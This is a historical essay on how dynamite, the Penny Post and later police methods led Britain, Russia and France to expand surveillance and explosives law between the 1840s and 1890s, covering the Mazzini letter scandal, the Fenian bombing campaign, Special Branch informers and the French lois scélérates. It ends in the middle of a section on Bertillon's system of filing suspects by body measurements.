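# New technologies, terrorism and the growth of state surveillance, from dynamite to AI

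## Policing before dynamite, and how to judge a new power

State surveillance is a government's watching people, identifying them, keeping records on them or intercepting their communications. Since the 1880s, governments have repeatedly extended it after attackers or criminals took up a new technology. Dynamite was the first case, followed by the telephone, the car, the airliner and the internet. AI is the current one, and writers on both sides of the argument over monitoring it appeal to the earlier cases.

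A surveillance power is the state's legal or practical ability to watch, identify, record or intercept people or their communications. Investigative capacity is the staff, files, laboratories and methods that let a state find out who did something or is planning to, whatever the law allows. A government can have one without the other. In the 1850s and 1860s, for example, Britain still had a wide legal power to open letters, although it had closed the office that opened them.

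### Gunpowder and dynamite

For roughly a thousand years, blowing something up took gunpowder, and usually a lot of it. The writer Steven Johnson explains what changed in *The Infernal Machine*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his book of the same name. Nitroglycerine, discovered in the nineteenth century, was far more powerful than gunpowder but so unstable that a jolt could set it off. An accident with it killed the brother of Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor who was trying to make it safe. Nobel's solution was dynamite, patented in 1867, which people could move and store without setting it off.

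Dynamite was intended for builders. Johnson reckons that it made blasting for sewers, subways and foundations five or ten times more productive. Its compactness and stability also suited attackers, who could carry a stick into a café in a coat pocket.

An attack in London in 1867, the year Nobel patented dynamite, shows how bombers operated without it. On 13 December members of the Irish Republican Brotherhood, a secret society seeking Irish independence whose members the British called Fenians, tried to free a comrade from the prison at Clerkenwell. They used a street trader's barrow to wheel gunpowder, estimated at about 200 to 550 pounds, up to the prison wall. The explosion brought down some sixty feet of wall and wrecked the tenements across the road, killing 12 people and injuring as many as 120. No prisoner escaped, because the prison authorities had received a warning and kept the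 inmates in their cells.

Gunpowder, then, could already kill on a large scale. Dynamite did away with the barrow.

The government's response to Clerkenwell was large but mostly temporary. It enrolled thousands of civilians as part-time police, called special constables. Benjamin Disraeli, then a leading minister, argued for suspending habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review his detention. London's police did not form a section to watch Irish republicans until 1883, after the Fenians had returned with dynamite.

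### What governments could see

The Clerkenwell prosecution also shows how little the Victorian state could establish about a man. Michael Barrett, the only person convicted of the killings, said he had been in Glasgow that day. Some witnesses supported him, and another placed him at the scene. The jury had to decide whose memory to trust, and Barrett was hanged.

Proving who a prisoner was could be just as hard. Few people carried a passport or any other identity document. Johnson told 99% Invisible that a man under arrest in New York could call himself Bill Jones, and the police could not show otherwise even if they had held him under a different name three days earlier. In *The Epic Struggle Between Anarchists and the Surveillance State*, Johnson adds that for nearly the whole century Americans would have found it preposterous that a police officer might solve a crime by forensic work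 instead of beating a confession out of a suspect. Prosecutors could bring federal charges, but the federal government employed hardly any detectives to gather the evidence, partly because Americans distrusted concentrating investigative power in Washington.

In Britain the distrust focused on the political police of the Continent. The French minister Joseph Fouché and his spies were notorious. In 1863 Thomas Erskine May, a constitutional historian, asked who could call men free when their steps are "tracked by spies and informers". *Privacy*, a chapter of a British report on surveillance powers, quotes him as an example of patriotic pride in the country's lack of political espionage. That pride was fairly new, since less than twenty years before May wrote, the British government had been reading an exile's letters for the benefit of the Austrian Empire.

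### The opening of Mazzini's letters

British ministers had opened mail for centuries. An ordinance of 1657 recommended a single national post office as the best means of discovering "dangerous and wicked designs" against the state. In 1710 Parliament forbade anyone to open a letter in the post without an express warrant from a Secretary of State, so ministers kept control of the practice. A Secret Department and a Deciphering Branch did the work. According to 1723 Constitutions' *The Secret Dept. of the Post Office*, ministers paid for this work out of secret service money and left it out of the Post Office's accounts. People in the 1790s knew about the work, and it caused no scandal.

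In 1840 the government introduced the Penny Post, a flat prepaid rate of one penny for a letter to anywhere in the country. According to *The Post Office Espionage Scandal*, an essay on the affair, the British posted about 76 million letters in 1839 and almost 350 million in 1850, a rise from about three a year for each person to thirteen. Families, lovers and businesses now depended on a service run by the same government that claimed the right to read their letters.

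Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian republican, had lived in London since 1837. He had founded Young Italy, a secret movement to unite the Italian states and end Austrian rule over part of them, and had planned several failed risings. Early in 1844 the Austrian ambassador, Baron Philipp von Neumann, asked the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, to keep watch on him. Graham signed a warrant on 1 March. Post Office staff took Mazzini's letters out of the mailbags, opened and copied them in an "Inner Room", resealed them and sent them on. The copies went to Graham and then to Lord Aberdeen, the Foreign Secretary, who gave Neumann either the text or the gist.

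Stone's *Joseph Mazzini, English Writers, and the Post Office Espionage Scandal* recounts how the victims uncovered this themselves. Mazzini passed a letter to his friend William Linton, an engraver active in Chartism, the mass working-class movement for the vote. Linton noticed that the seal had a double impression. Mazzini then asked his correspondents to enclose tiny grains in their envelopes, and the grains were gone when the envelopes arrived. He also found that someone had altered the time stamps to hide a two-hour delay.

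On 14 June Thomas Duncombe, a radical MP, presented a petition to the House of Commons. Graham replied that Parliament had placed its confidence in the minister who held the power and that inquiring into his reasons would not serve the public good. Mazzini told the House of Lords in his own petition, summarised in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that he had not broken an English law in seven years. On 24 June Duncombe presented another petition and alleged that officials had opened 60 or 70 letters from 25 to 30 people under a single warrant. It remained in dispute whether the law required a separate warrant for each letter. Duncombe's motion for an inquiry failed by 208 votes to 164, according to a later speech of his in Hansard.

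By then the dispute had spread beyond Parliament. The magazine *Punch* printed "Anti-Graham" envelopes, and Charles Dickens wrote around the seals of two letters that Sir James need not trouble to close them again. *The Times* called the practice un-English, although it and other papers later defended action on grounds of national security. Hardly anyone wanted the power abolished. The essayist Thomas Carlyle called sealed letters sacred but would have allowed them to be opened to stop another Gunpowder Plot. Vincent notes in *Surveillance, privacy and history* that no MP demanded an end to all surveillance; critics preferred a law requiring the Post Office to tell people when it had opened their mail.

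The most damaging accusation was that London had passed on the plans of Attilio and Emilio Bandiera, two young Venetians who were officers in the Austrian navy. They landed in Calabria in June 1844 to start a rising, and the Neapolitan authorities captured and shot them. Emilio had written to Mazzini on 1 May. Stone finds historians divided. Some hold the British government responsible for the brothers' deaths. However, there is evidence from the Milan archives that Austria already knew of the plot, and the brothers' companions included an agent provocateur, a police agent who encourages or organises the crime that he reports. F. B. Smith, who worked through Graham's papers, thought that the British material probably lengthened the Austrians' list of people to arrest but did not betray the brothers.

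Official accounts of the letter-opening conflicted. Aberdeen told the Lords that nothing from the letters had gone to a foreign power. In April 1845 the Irish MP Richard Sheil moved a resolution of regret, printed in Hansard. He pointed out that the Commons committee had said information was passed to a foreign power, though it assured the House that this implicated nobody within that power's reach. Sheil accepted Aberdeen's word about Calabria but was uneasy about Bologna, where the papal government had executed six men about six weeks after the letter-opening began.

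That committee was one of two, one in each House, that the government conceded in July 1844. Both sat in secret, and ministers chose members unlikely to sympathise with Mazzini and directed them to examine the law and history of letter-opening instead of his case. Both committees found that governments had long used the power and that several Acts of Parliament recognised it, and neither called it unlawful.

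Even so, the government closed the Post Office's "secret branch", which handled foreign letters, and the deciphering office. It also almost stopped issuing warrants to open letters secretly. Vincent says this pause lasted three decades and calls it the only period since at least the sixteenth century without postal surveillance. The historian Bernard Porter, whom *Privacy* quotes, dates the general end of domestic political espionage to shortly after 1848 and its return to the early 1880s. On his dating, the scandal may not have been the only cause, since Chartism, the domestic threat that had most alarmed Graham's generation, collapsed in 1848.

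The legal power to open letters survived the scandal intact. In 1957 a committee of Privy Councillors (senior politicians and judges), which the government had asked to review interception, reported that the law on opening letters was "substantially the same" as in 1844. Parliament had re-enacted the clause of 1710 in 1837, 1908 and 1953 with little change. Because the scandal had removed only people and an office, a later Home Secretary who wanted letters opened could hire new staff without asking Parliament.

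### Three routes from a technology to surveillance

Dynamite and the Penny Post both led governments to watch people more, but for different reasons. Dynamite gave attackers a weapon, so the state wanted to know who was buying, carrying or planning to use it. The Penny Post carried much of the nation's private life, which made it an obvious place for the government to look for Mazzini's plans.

Fingerprinting gave the state itself a new tool, so it belongs to neither case. With a file of prints, an officer could show that the man who called himself Bill Jones had a conviction under another name. This did not depend on attackers adopting a new weapon, although fear of attackers helped police chiefs win the money and authority for it.

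The route by which a power arises affects what we should expect later. If bombers give up bombing, the case for a power aimed at them weakens, at least on paper. The case for monitoring a channel such as the post has no equivalent point at which it weakens. Vincent found no drop in letter-writing after the scandal of 1844, and by 1914 the annual traffic had reached three and a half billion, so the temptation to open letters grew whether or not anyone was plotting. An instrument such as a fingerprint file identifies a burglar as readily as an anarchist, so the police have reasons to keep it long after the anarchists have gone.

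### Four tests of a new power

*Was the power new?* Graham's power to open letters was not new, though Sheil maintained that no earlier minister had handed the contents of private letters to a foreign government. Officials often extend an old power to cover a new technology. The Privy Councillors learned that until 1937 the Post Office had tapped telephones without a warrant at the request of the police or the Security Service. That year, although Parliament had never voted on the matter, the Home Office decided that the power to open letters also covered telephone calls, and ministers began to sign warrants for tapping them.

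*Did it outlast the threat?* Many critics of emergency powers expect a ratchet, in which powers gained in an emergency shrink afterwards but not to their original level. Scholars dispute how often this happens. The Mazzini affair counts against a strong version of the claim, because investigative capacity fell below its earlier level and stayed there for a generation, while the law did not change.

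*Did officials turn it on others?* Function creep is the use of a power against people or for purposes other than those the state created it for. The rulers of 1657 justified reading the mail as a defence against plots. From 1909 officials used the same power to look for illegal lottery tickets, and in the 1930s they used it to look for obscene material. Function creep can also be reversed, as when the Home Office gave up the lottery warrants in 1953.

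*Did it work?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer. The Privy Councillors concluded that interception was effective, citing the Metropolitan Police's 57 arrests of major criminals for every hundred telephone lines it tapped between 1953 and 1956. But they acknowledged that the police might have caught the same people by other means, and they conceded that interception had not greatly reduced the traffic in lottery tickets. Much of their evidence came from the ministers who had signed the warrants and the agencies that used them. The Metropolitan Police had destroyed its warrants from 1937 to 1946 as it cancelled them, and the Security Service had destroyed its detailed records from before 1952. For the earlier years, therefore, even with access to secret files, they could count the warrants but not the interceptions.

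## Britain and the Irish bombing campaign, 1881–1914

When the Fenians returned to bombing Britain in 1881, their leaders and most of their money were in the United States. Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa had settled in New York after the British government released him from prison on condition that he went abroad. He raised a "skirmishing fund" among Irish Americans, and his followers, the United Irishmen of America, carried out the first attacks. Clan na Gael, a larger secret society headed by the Chicago lawyer Alexander Sullivan, began sending its own teams in 1883.

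### The attacks

The first bomb, at a barracks in Salford on 14 January 1881, killed a young boy. Over the next two years the bombers attacked Liverpool Town Hall, the Lord Mayor's residence in London, a gasworks in Glasgow, and barracks and police buildings in Chester and Liverpool. On 15 March 1883 they set off a bomb at government offices in Whitehall and another at *The Times*.

Later that year they turned to the railways. Two bombs on the London Underground on 30 October 1883 injured about 70 people, nearly all at Praed Street station in Paddington. In February 1884 a bomb wrecked the left-luggage room at Victoria, and police found three more at other stations before they went off. In May the bombers hit Scotland Yard, including the offices of the detectives hunting them. That December William Mackey Lomasney, a veteran of the movement, blew himself up while planting a bomb under London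 Bridge.

The most spectacular attack came on Saturday 24 January 1885. A visitor to the Houses of Parliament pointed out a smoking bag on the steps between the crypt chapel and Westminster Hall. Constable William Cole picked it up and ran into the Hall, hoping to reach the yard outside, but something hot leaked from the bag and burned his hand, so he dropped it. The explosion threw him and another constable into the crater it tore in the floor. Seconds later a second bomb went off in the empty chamber of the House of Commons, and a third exploded at the Tower of London. The three bombs injured the two constables and four visitors. Two men, James Cunningham and Harry Burton, received life sentences. The campaign ended there, apart from some dynamite found on a London street in February.

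The campaign is usually said to have killed four people and injured 86, but neither figure is certain. The four deaths match the boy at Salford and three bombers at London Bridge, though some accounts put only two men at the bridge. The injuries usually reported for each explosion add up to nearly 100. On any count, the campaign killed fewer people in four years than the single gunpowder explosion at Clerkenwell. Dynamite let the Fenians strike often, in crowded places and at the centre of government, which frightened people far more than the number of deaths would suggest.

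### An Act passed in a day

In early April 1883, police broke up Clan na Gael's first team. One of its members, who called himself Alfred Whitehead, was making nitroglycerine behind a paint shop in Birmingham. An employee of his chemical supplier wondered why a decorator needed so much glycerine and told the police. They watched the shop, followed the couriers to London and arrested the team's leader, Dr Thomas Gallagher.

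On Friday 6 April the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, gave notice in the Commons of an explosives bill and, according to Hansard, warned that he would ask for extraordinary speed. He introduced it on Monday 9 April, and the Commons passed it through every stage that evening without amendment. The Lords suspended their own rules to pass it and adjourned at half past eleven. The bill became law the next day.

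Most of the nine sections of the *Explosive Substances Act 1883* remain in force, according to its current text.

| Section | What Parliament enacted in 1883 | What later Parliaments did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Causing an explosion likely to endanger life or seriously damage property, even if it does no harm: up to life | Kept the maximum of life |
| 3 | Attempting or conspiring to cause such an explosion in the UK, or keeping explosives with that intent: up to 20 years | Raised the maximum to life in 1977; extended the offence in 2006 to plots against targets in any country |
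| 4 | Making or having explosives in suspicious circumstances, unless the accused shows a lawful object: up to 14 years | Raised the maximum to life in 2015 |
| 5 | Helping with money, premises or materials: the same punishment as the bomber | Left it in place |
| 6 | On the Attorney General's order, a magistrate may question witnesses on oath before anyone faces a charge | Kept the power; repealed the rule that this magistrate could not also send the witness for trial |
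| 7 | No prosecution may go ahead without the Attorney General's consent | Kept the requirement |
| 8 | Police may use the search powers of the Explosives Act 1875; ships' masters may break open suspicious boxes | Kept the police search powers |
| 9 | "Explosive substance" includes ingredients, apparatus and parts of apparatus | Kept the definition |

Sections 2 and 3 mostly filled gaps in the older law. Under an Act of 1861, a person who kept explosives to commit a serious crime faced at most two years in prison, and hardly anyone in Parliament objected to a longer sentence.

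Section 4 was the contentious part. Under section 3, a prosecutor had to prove what the accused intended to do with his explosives. Under section 4, he had only to prove that the accused had made or knowingly possessed them in circumstances that gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. The accused then had to show that his purpose was lawful. English law did not yet generally let defendants testify at their own trials, so the section allowed the accused and his or her spouse to give evidence. According to Hansard, Harcourt argued in the Commons that the principle was old. The law already required a man caught at night with a picklock to explain himself, he said, so it could surely require the same of a man with a hundredweight of nitroglycerine.

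The MP James Stansfeld answered with the case of a poacher. A poor man who kept an ounce of gunpowder to shoot someone else's pheasants had no lawful object, so under the wording he would be a felon. James Bulwer, a lawyer, agreed with this reading and said that five minutes' redrafting would fix the problem. Another MP, Charles Hopwood, moved an amendment to limit the suspicion to the purposes named in the Act. The government refused because prosecutors would then have to prove much the same intent as under section 3, which was the difficulty it wanted to avoid. The Attorney General had already pointed out that any prosecution required the consent of the government's law officers. Robert Reid replied that an official's consent could not justify a law that was wrong in itself. The government's spokesman then volunteered a more extreme example, a man carrying a basket of sawdust, which manufacturers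 mixed with nitroglycerine, and said that the Attorney General would stop such a case.

Section 6, by contrast, came from emergency legislation for Ireland, and Harcourt credited it with tracing the men who had stabbed two senior members of the Irish government to death in Phoenix Park, Dublin, in May 1882. A witness could not refuse to answer on the ground that he might incriminate himself, but the prosecution could not use his answers against him except for perjury. The British version had no time limit, although Parliament had given the Irish version only three years to run, as Lord Cranbrook pointed out in the Lords.

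The lack of an expiry date produced the sharpest argument of the night. In the Commons, the opposition's first speaker supported the bill but would have preferred section 4 to last only two years. Legislators now call this a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the Lords, according to Hansard, the Conservative leader Lord Salisbury complained that the government was using a panic to change the criminal law permanently. He noted that the definition of explosives included sulphuric acid, cotton waste and a chemical that photographers used. He would have given ministers a temporary measure at once.

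Harcourt answered that a temporary law would look like a product of panic and carry less authority. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Selborne, gave a better reason. This conspiracy might pass, he said, but anybody who wished the country harm would still know that such substances were easy to make, move and use. Because the danger was permanent, he thought the law should be permanent too, at least until science found a way to make explosives harmless.

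Selborne was right that people would go on making bombs, and prosecutors used the Act against the Irish Republican Army in 1939. His argument justifies a permanent law on explosives, but it doesn't show that section 4 had to take the form it did, or that one evening was long enough to draft it. Later Parliaments had plenty of time to reconsider, and they raised the penalties. The power therefore grew after the emergency had passed, whereas under a ratchet it would have shrunk a little.

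The Crown Prosecution Service reminds its lawyers that the burden of explanation still falls on the accused, and it treats a petrol bomb as an explosive substance. The courts were still working out what counts as a lawful object in 2020. Chez Copeland had made HMTD, a very sensitive explosive, in April 2018, and told the police that he wanted to experiment with it. Prosecutors charged him under section 4. The UK Supreme Court decided by a majority that experimenting out of private interest could be a lawful object, so a jury ought to hear the defence.

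### Detectives, informers and Edward Jenkinson

Within days of the Whitehall explosion in March 1883, the Metropolitan Police set up a Special Irish Branch of about a dozen detectives inside its Criminal Investigation Department. Parliament never voted on this half of the response, which needed no new law. The detectives had time to do what any constable could already do lawfully: sit in Irish pubs, follow suspects, cultivate informers and write down what they learned.

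The police had their best chance to intercept the bombers at the ports, where American dynamite and the men who were to use it usually arrived. In the summer of 1881, searchers at Liverpool had found disguised explosives aboard two steamers, the *Malta* and the *Bavaria*. Detectives and Irish policemen now watched passengers at the main ports and searched the luggage of arrivals from America. Bombers could avoid carrying explosives through these searches by making them in Britain, as Whitehead did.

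Britain depended on agents in the United States to know whom to watch for. The best placed was Thomas Beach, an Englishman who had fought in the American Civil War under the name Henri Le Caron. He joined the Fenians, rose in Clan na Gael and posted copies of its papers to Robert Anderson, an adviser at the Home Office. He stayed undiscovered until 1889, when he gave evidence to a commission investigating the Irish leader Charles Stewart Parnell. Le Caron later described his work in *Twenty-Five Years in the Secret Service*.

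Edward Jenkinson ran a separate network. A former official in British India, he took charge of police intelligence in Dublin in 1882, after the Phoenix Park murders, and Harcourt brought him to London in 1884. Jenkinson paid his own informers in Britain and America and kept their names from Scotland Yard. He also stationed Irish policemen in London, who shadowed the same suspects as the Special Irish Branch. He thought the Yard's detectives were incompetent and would expose his sources. James Monro, who headed the Criminal Investigation Department from 1884, thought Jenkinson was running an unauthorised police force in his jurisdiction. Anderson would not share Le Caron with either of them. Early in 1887 a new Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, removed Jenkinson and gave Monro control of the secret work.

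Some historians see this episode as the work of authoritarian officials, trained in Ireland and India, who brought colonial methods home behind the backs of liberal politicians. Jenkinson's career fits that account well. Others see officials improvising badly, and his feud with Monro fits their view. Harcourt plainly wanted a lasting organisation, but three sets of spies hid their informers from one another, so it is hard to see a design.

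### Plots with policemen in them

An informer may have to join a plot to learn much of value, and may then become an agent provocateur. There were suspicions of this from the start of the campaign. "Red Jim" McDermott, a friend of O'Donovan Rossa from Brooklyn, came over in 1883 and urged republicans in Cork and Liverpool to start bombing. Police then arrested the men he had met. They also arrested McDermott that August but soon released him, and most historians think he was one of Jenkinson's agents. In April 1884 police caught the Fenian John Daly with explosives at Birkenhead. Daly claimed that an agent had supplied them, and the chief constable of Birmingham later told a local alderman privately that this was true.

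The largest dispute is over a plot to bomb Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee celebrations in June 1887. Clan na Gael sent General Francis Millen to Europe to direct it and several men to London with dynamite. Millen had been selling information to the British on and off since the 1860s, and Jenkinson had taken him on again. No bomb exploded. A court sentenced two of the men, Thomas Callan and Michael Harkins, to fifteen years each. Christy Campbell, in *Fenian Fire* (2002), argued that the plot was in large part the government's own, and that Salisbury, by now prime minister, knew of Millen's role and stood to gain from linking Parnell's party with dynamite.

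Millen's dealings with the British are well established, but it is much less certain that they amounted to a government plot. Callan and Harkins had real dynamite and the backing of a real organisation, and Millen may have been deceiving both sides for money. Jenkinson is said to have destroyed his papers when he left, so historians have to infer his instructions to Millen from what Millen did.

The evidence of police provocation is stronger in the Walsall case. In January 1892 police arrested six anarchists there and in London over parts for a bomb, which the men said was for use in Russia. Under section 9 of the 1883 Act, parts were enough for a prosecution. The idea had reached the men through Auguste Coulon, a London anarchist whom police did not arrest. At the trial the defence asked Inspector William Melville of Special Branch whether he had paid Coulon, and the judge would not make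 him answer. The jury acquitted two of the men, while three received ten years and one received five. In 1895 Patrick McIntyre, a former Branch sergeant, told a newspaper that Coulon had been a police agent and had started the plot. About a century later, researchers found payments to Coulon in the Branch's ledgers.

So Melville was paying Coulon, but the ledgers do not show whether he told Coulon to start a plot or merely paid for news of one without asking where it came from. The prisoners served the same sentences either way, and Walsall counted at the time as a success for the Branch. Anyone who judges secret policing by its convictions has to allow for the possibility that the police instigated the plot.

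### Why the bombing stopped

The timing makes it hard to give the Explosive Substances Act much of the credit. The police caught Gallagher and Whitehead before the bill existed, and prosecutors convicted them under the Treason Felony Act of 1848. The bombings on the Underground, at Scotland Yard and in Parliament all came after the new Act passed in April 1883. Its longer sentences may have deterred some volunteers, but nobody can know how many.

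Arrests did more, because they removed trained, experienced men, and the Clan had few of them. By early 1885 Gallagher's team, Daly and the January bombers were in custody, and Lomasney was dead. Informers helped lead to some of the arrests, but Whitehead's supplier, who was not an agent, helped lead to one of the most important. Several of the bombers' clockwork timers also failed.

The movement in America was breaking up. O'Donovan Rossa's group and the Clan had never trusted each other, and in the mid-1880s the Clan itself split between Sullivan's supporters and those of John Devoy, who accused Sullivan of misusing its funds. American opinion had also turned against the bombings, and the Senate condemned the attack on Parliament within days.

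Another possible explanation is Home Rule, the proposal to give Ireland its own parliament within the United Kingdom. At the general election late in 1885, Parnell's party won 86 seats and held the balance of power, and in 1886 William Gladstone introduced a Home Rule bill. Irish Americans had good reason to hold back while Parnell was making progress. But the last explosion was in January 1885, ten months before the election, so Home Rule better explains why the bombing did not resume than why it stopped. The Jubilee plot came a year after the Commons rejected the bill, which also fits this explanation if the Clan was really behind the plot.

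The police probably shortened the campaign, mostly through ordinary detective work, helped by the bombers' failures and quarrels. Politics kept it from starting again on the same scale.

### The Branch without the Fenians

The Branch continued its work as the Irish threat declined. It dropped "Irish" from its name, in 1886 by some accounts and after 1891 by others, and its detectives turned to the foreign anarchists who had taken refuge in London.

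The Branch, which the government had created in 1883 to find dynamite, went on to watch people who merely associated with anarchists. In the late 1890s John Sweeney, a Branch detective, began attending meetings of the Legitimation League, which campaigned for the rights of children born outside marriage and for freer sexual relations. The police worried that anarchists would take it over. In 1898 Sweeney bought a copy of Havelock Ellis's *Sexual Inversion*, a scientific study of homosexuality, from the League's secretary, George Bedborough, and arrested him for selling an obscene book. The League collapsed after the arrest.

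From 1909 Branch officers watched the suffragettes, the militant campaigners for women's votes, who were then mostly breaking windows and disrupting meetings. By 1913 some of them were setting fire to empty buildings and planting bombs, including one at a house being built for David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The Branch's original purpose covered watching the bombers but not everyone who wanted the vote, and detectives who took notes at public meetings could not easily watch one group without the other. The Branch also watched Indian nationalists, particularly after a student shot dead an India Office official in London in 1909.

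The pattern continued through the twentieth century. Special Branch infiltrated trade unions, and in 2021 Norman Tebbit, an employment secretary in the early 1980s, confirmed that it had spied on union leaders. In 1968 it set up an undercover squad whose officers lived for years under false names among left-wing protesters. A public inquiry, set up after revelations about the squad's conduct, concluded in 2023 that the squad's methods in its early decades had not been justified. During these years the Branch also investigated bombers, from the Provisional IRA to the men who attacked London's transport in July 2005. In October 2006, 123 years after the Branch was founded, the Metropolitan Police merged it with the Anti-Terrorist Branch, and the merged unit continued its work.

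The Act was put to much narrower use than the Branch. Section 4 might treat a poacher unfairly, but a prosecution under it still required an explosive, an ingredient or a piece of apparatus. The Branch's detectives could investigate anyone once they had an instruction to do so, and they wrote many of those instructions themselves.

### "The Ethics of Dynamite"

Auberon Herbert attacked this approach in an essay in the May 1894 *Contemporary Review*. He had been a Liberal MP in the 1870s but had since come to reject almost all government. Mack (1978), in *Herbert & State Compulsion*, calls his doctrine "thorough" individualism, which holds that people who do not coerce others should have complete freedom. Herbert was writing about the anarchist bombings in Paris, not the Fenian campaign, but the countermeasures he had in mind were much the same.

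Herbert defined governing as using threats to make people do what they do not want to do. By that definition, a man who threatens to put a pound of dynamite in your study unless you obey him is governing you, without ballot boxes or speeches. Herbert therefore called dynamite "a purer essence of government", in the passage that heads the Online Library of Liberty's *Auberon Herbert discusses the “essence of government”*. He did not think that elections exempted the state from the comparison. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019), he asked how a man with no rights over his own body could hold a ten-millionth share of unlimited rights over everybody else's. He believed that the dynamiter had learned from governments that force entitles its user to obedience, and that more force would only repeat the lesson.

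In the essay, which the Future of Freedom Foundation quotes at length, Herbert therefore predicted that governments would be tempted to multiply punishments, hire more official spies, forbid public meetings, interfere with the press and search visitors to parliaments. He expected these measures to be clumsy and "in the end fruitless", and to lead to a bitter time.

*The Magazines*, a review column in *The Spectator* of 5 May 1894, called Herbert's essay a curious paradox, pleasant to read and of no other value. Ten weeks earlier, the same paper's *The Maleficent Aspects of Knowledge* had blamed the new crimes on the spread of chemical knowledge. It argued that hatred of society was old, but that chemistry had given those who felt it the means to attack. This is close to Selborne's argument of 1883, and it is the best reply to Herbert on Harcourt's side. If the danger comes from what anyone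 can mix from acid and glycerine, even a government that coerced nobody would have to deal with people like Whitehead.

Herbert's own principles support the same conclusion, and he has very little to say against sections 2 and 3 of the Act. He allowed force in defence of peaceful people, and a man making nitroglycerine to blow up strangers is plainly not peaceful. Even the Future of Freedom Foundation, which admires the essay, thinks he may have left too little room for self-defence. A jury trial for possessing explosives is not equivalent to a bomb in a study just because both involve compulsion.

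Herbert does better on the size of the threat and on the spies. According to an editorial of about 1892, summarised in the Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical Project's *The Progress of the World*, London's omnibuses killed more people every year than assassins had killed with dynamite since its invention. Harcourt could answer that the bombers were deliberately attacking Parliament, and that the next bomb might go off when the chamber was full. That justifies catching bombers but not sending a detective to the Legitimation League, and Herbert's warning about official spies has more evidence behind it than any of his others. Salisbury's time limit would have met part of the objection and left Harcourt his law, but it would have applied only to the Act, and the Branch did not depend on an Act.

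## Anarchist attacks and police cooperation across Europe

On 13 March 1881 members of the People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, attacked Tsar Alexander II with hand-thrown bombs in St Petersburg. The first bomb damaged his carriage. When he got out, a second man threw another at his feet, killing them both. Jensen (2009) notes in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* that such bombs were reliable only within about a metre, so the throwers did not expect to survive.

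### Russia's political police

That August the new tsar's government issued a law that let officials place a province under special protection. There they could search homes, close newspapers and banish people without trial. The law was to last three years, the kind of limit Lord Salisbury wanted for Britain's explosives bill in 1883. Russia had no parliament before 1906 that could refuse to renew the Russian law, and the government kept renewing it until the monarchy fell in 1917.

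Russia's political police, commonly called the Okhrana, also expanded abroad. According to Liang's *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914* (1980), they worked from the Russian embassy in Paris and dealt directly with police in Berlin, Munich, Darmstadt and Hamburg, because revolutionaries crossed Germany on their way home.

Russia had the largest political police force abroad and suffered the most political violence. Jensen puts political murders in Russia at 4,000 in 1906 and 1907 alone. The revolution of 1905 had broken the state's authority in much of the country, so the figure is not a fair measure of the Okhrana's work. The death of Prime Minister Pyotr Stolypin in 1911 is harder to excuse, because the police had given his assassin a ticket to the Kiev opera, where the shooting took place. The assassin, Dmitrii Bogrov, was a police informer whose former comrades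 had found him out.

Anarchists admired what the People's Will had done, although the group was not itself anarchist. At a congress in London in July 1881, anarchists endorsed propaganda of the deed, the doctrine that violent acts would rouse the masses where words had failed. By Jensen's count, anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. The attacks frightened many governments despite the small number of deaths, partly because the dead included presidents, prime ministers and a king.

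### The French bombings and the "lois scélérates"

In March 1892 an anarchist who called himself Ravachol bombed the Paris homes of a judge and a prosecutor who had helped convict anarchists beaten by police after a May Day march. France executed him that July. On 9 December 1893 Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies, partly to avenge Ravachol, but killed nobody. France executed Vaillant too, and a week later Émile Henry bombed the customers of the Café Terminus. In Lyon on 24 June 1894, the Italian anarchist Sante Caserio stabbed to death President Sadi Carnot, who had refused to pardon Vaillant. The sociologist Deflem (2005) reports in *'Wild Beasts Without Nationality'* that eleven bombings killed nine people in Paris between March 1892 and June 1894.

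Parliament passed three laws in under eight months. Critics called them the *lois scélérates*, or villainous laws.

The first law, of 12 December 1893, extended existing press law, which already banned direct incitement to murder or arson, to cover glorifying such acts in print. It also let magistrates seize newspapers and jail the writers before trial. The Chamber passed the bill two days after Vaillant's bomb and, according to *Les crises de la IIIe République*, refused a deputy's request for a pause to read it.

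The second law, passed on 18 December, imposed hard labour for membership of any association formed to prepare crimes against people or property, however small or short-lived. Even an "understanding" between people was enough. A member escaped punishment if he informed on the others before a prosecution began.

The third law, of 28 July 1894, dealt with anarchist propaganda by name but did not define it. It covered print, private incitement, and attempts to turn soldiers against their duties. Judges now heard these cases without a jury and could forbid newspapers to report them.

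Police searched 552 homes on New Year's Day 1894. In August, in the Trial of the Thirty, prosecutors used the second law to charge thirty people with belonging to a single criminal association. The defendants included the anarchist writers Jean Grave and Sébastien Faure, the art critic Félix Fénéon and several burglars. The jury rejected this charge, acquitting all the writers and convicting three men of burglary and other ordinary offences.

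In *Les Lois Scélérates de 1893-1894* (1899), de Pressensé, Un Juriste and Pouget placed the laws of 1893 and 1894 in a longer history of French panics, in which reactionaries exploited an attack and people lost liberty in exchange for false security. "Un Juriste" was Léon Blum, a future prime minister. Later events partly supported the three writers. In the 1920s prosecutors used the law of July 1894 against communists who urged soldiers to disobey. Parliament did not repeal that law until 1992, and criminal association and glorifying crimes are still offences in France under amended laws.

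### Turning a suspect into a searchable record

A police force could own thousands of photographs and still fail to find the one it needed, because they were filed by name and a suspect could give a false one. In the early 1880s, Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police headquarters, solved this problem by filing people by their body measurements.

Under his system, known as anthropometry or Bertillonage, a clerk took eleven measurements that hardly change in an adult, including the length and breadth of the head, the left foot and the left middle finger. He recorded them on a card, which also held the eye colour, any scars, and photographs of the full face and profile. He classed the head length as small, medium or large, then did the same for the other measurements. Five measurements with three classes each gave 243 groups, so if the cards were spread evenly, a search through 90,000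 was reduced to about 370. The remaining measurements narrowed the search further, and the clerk used the scars and photographs to confirm a match.

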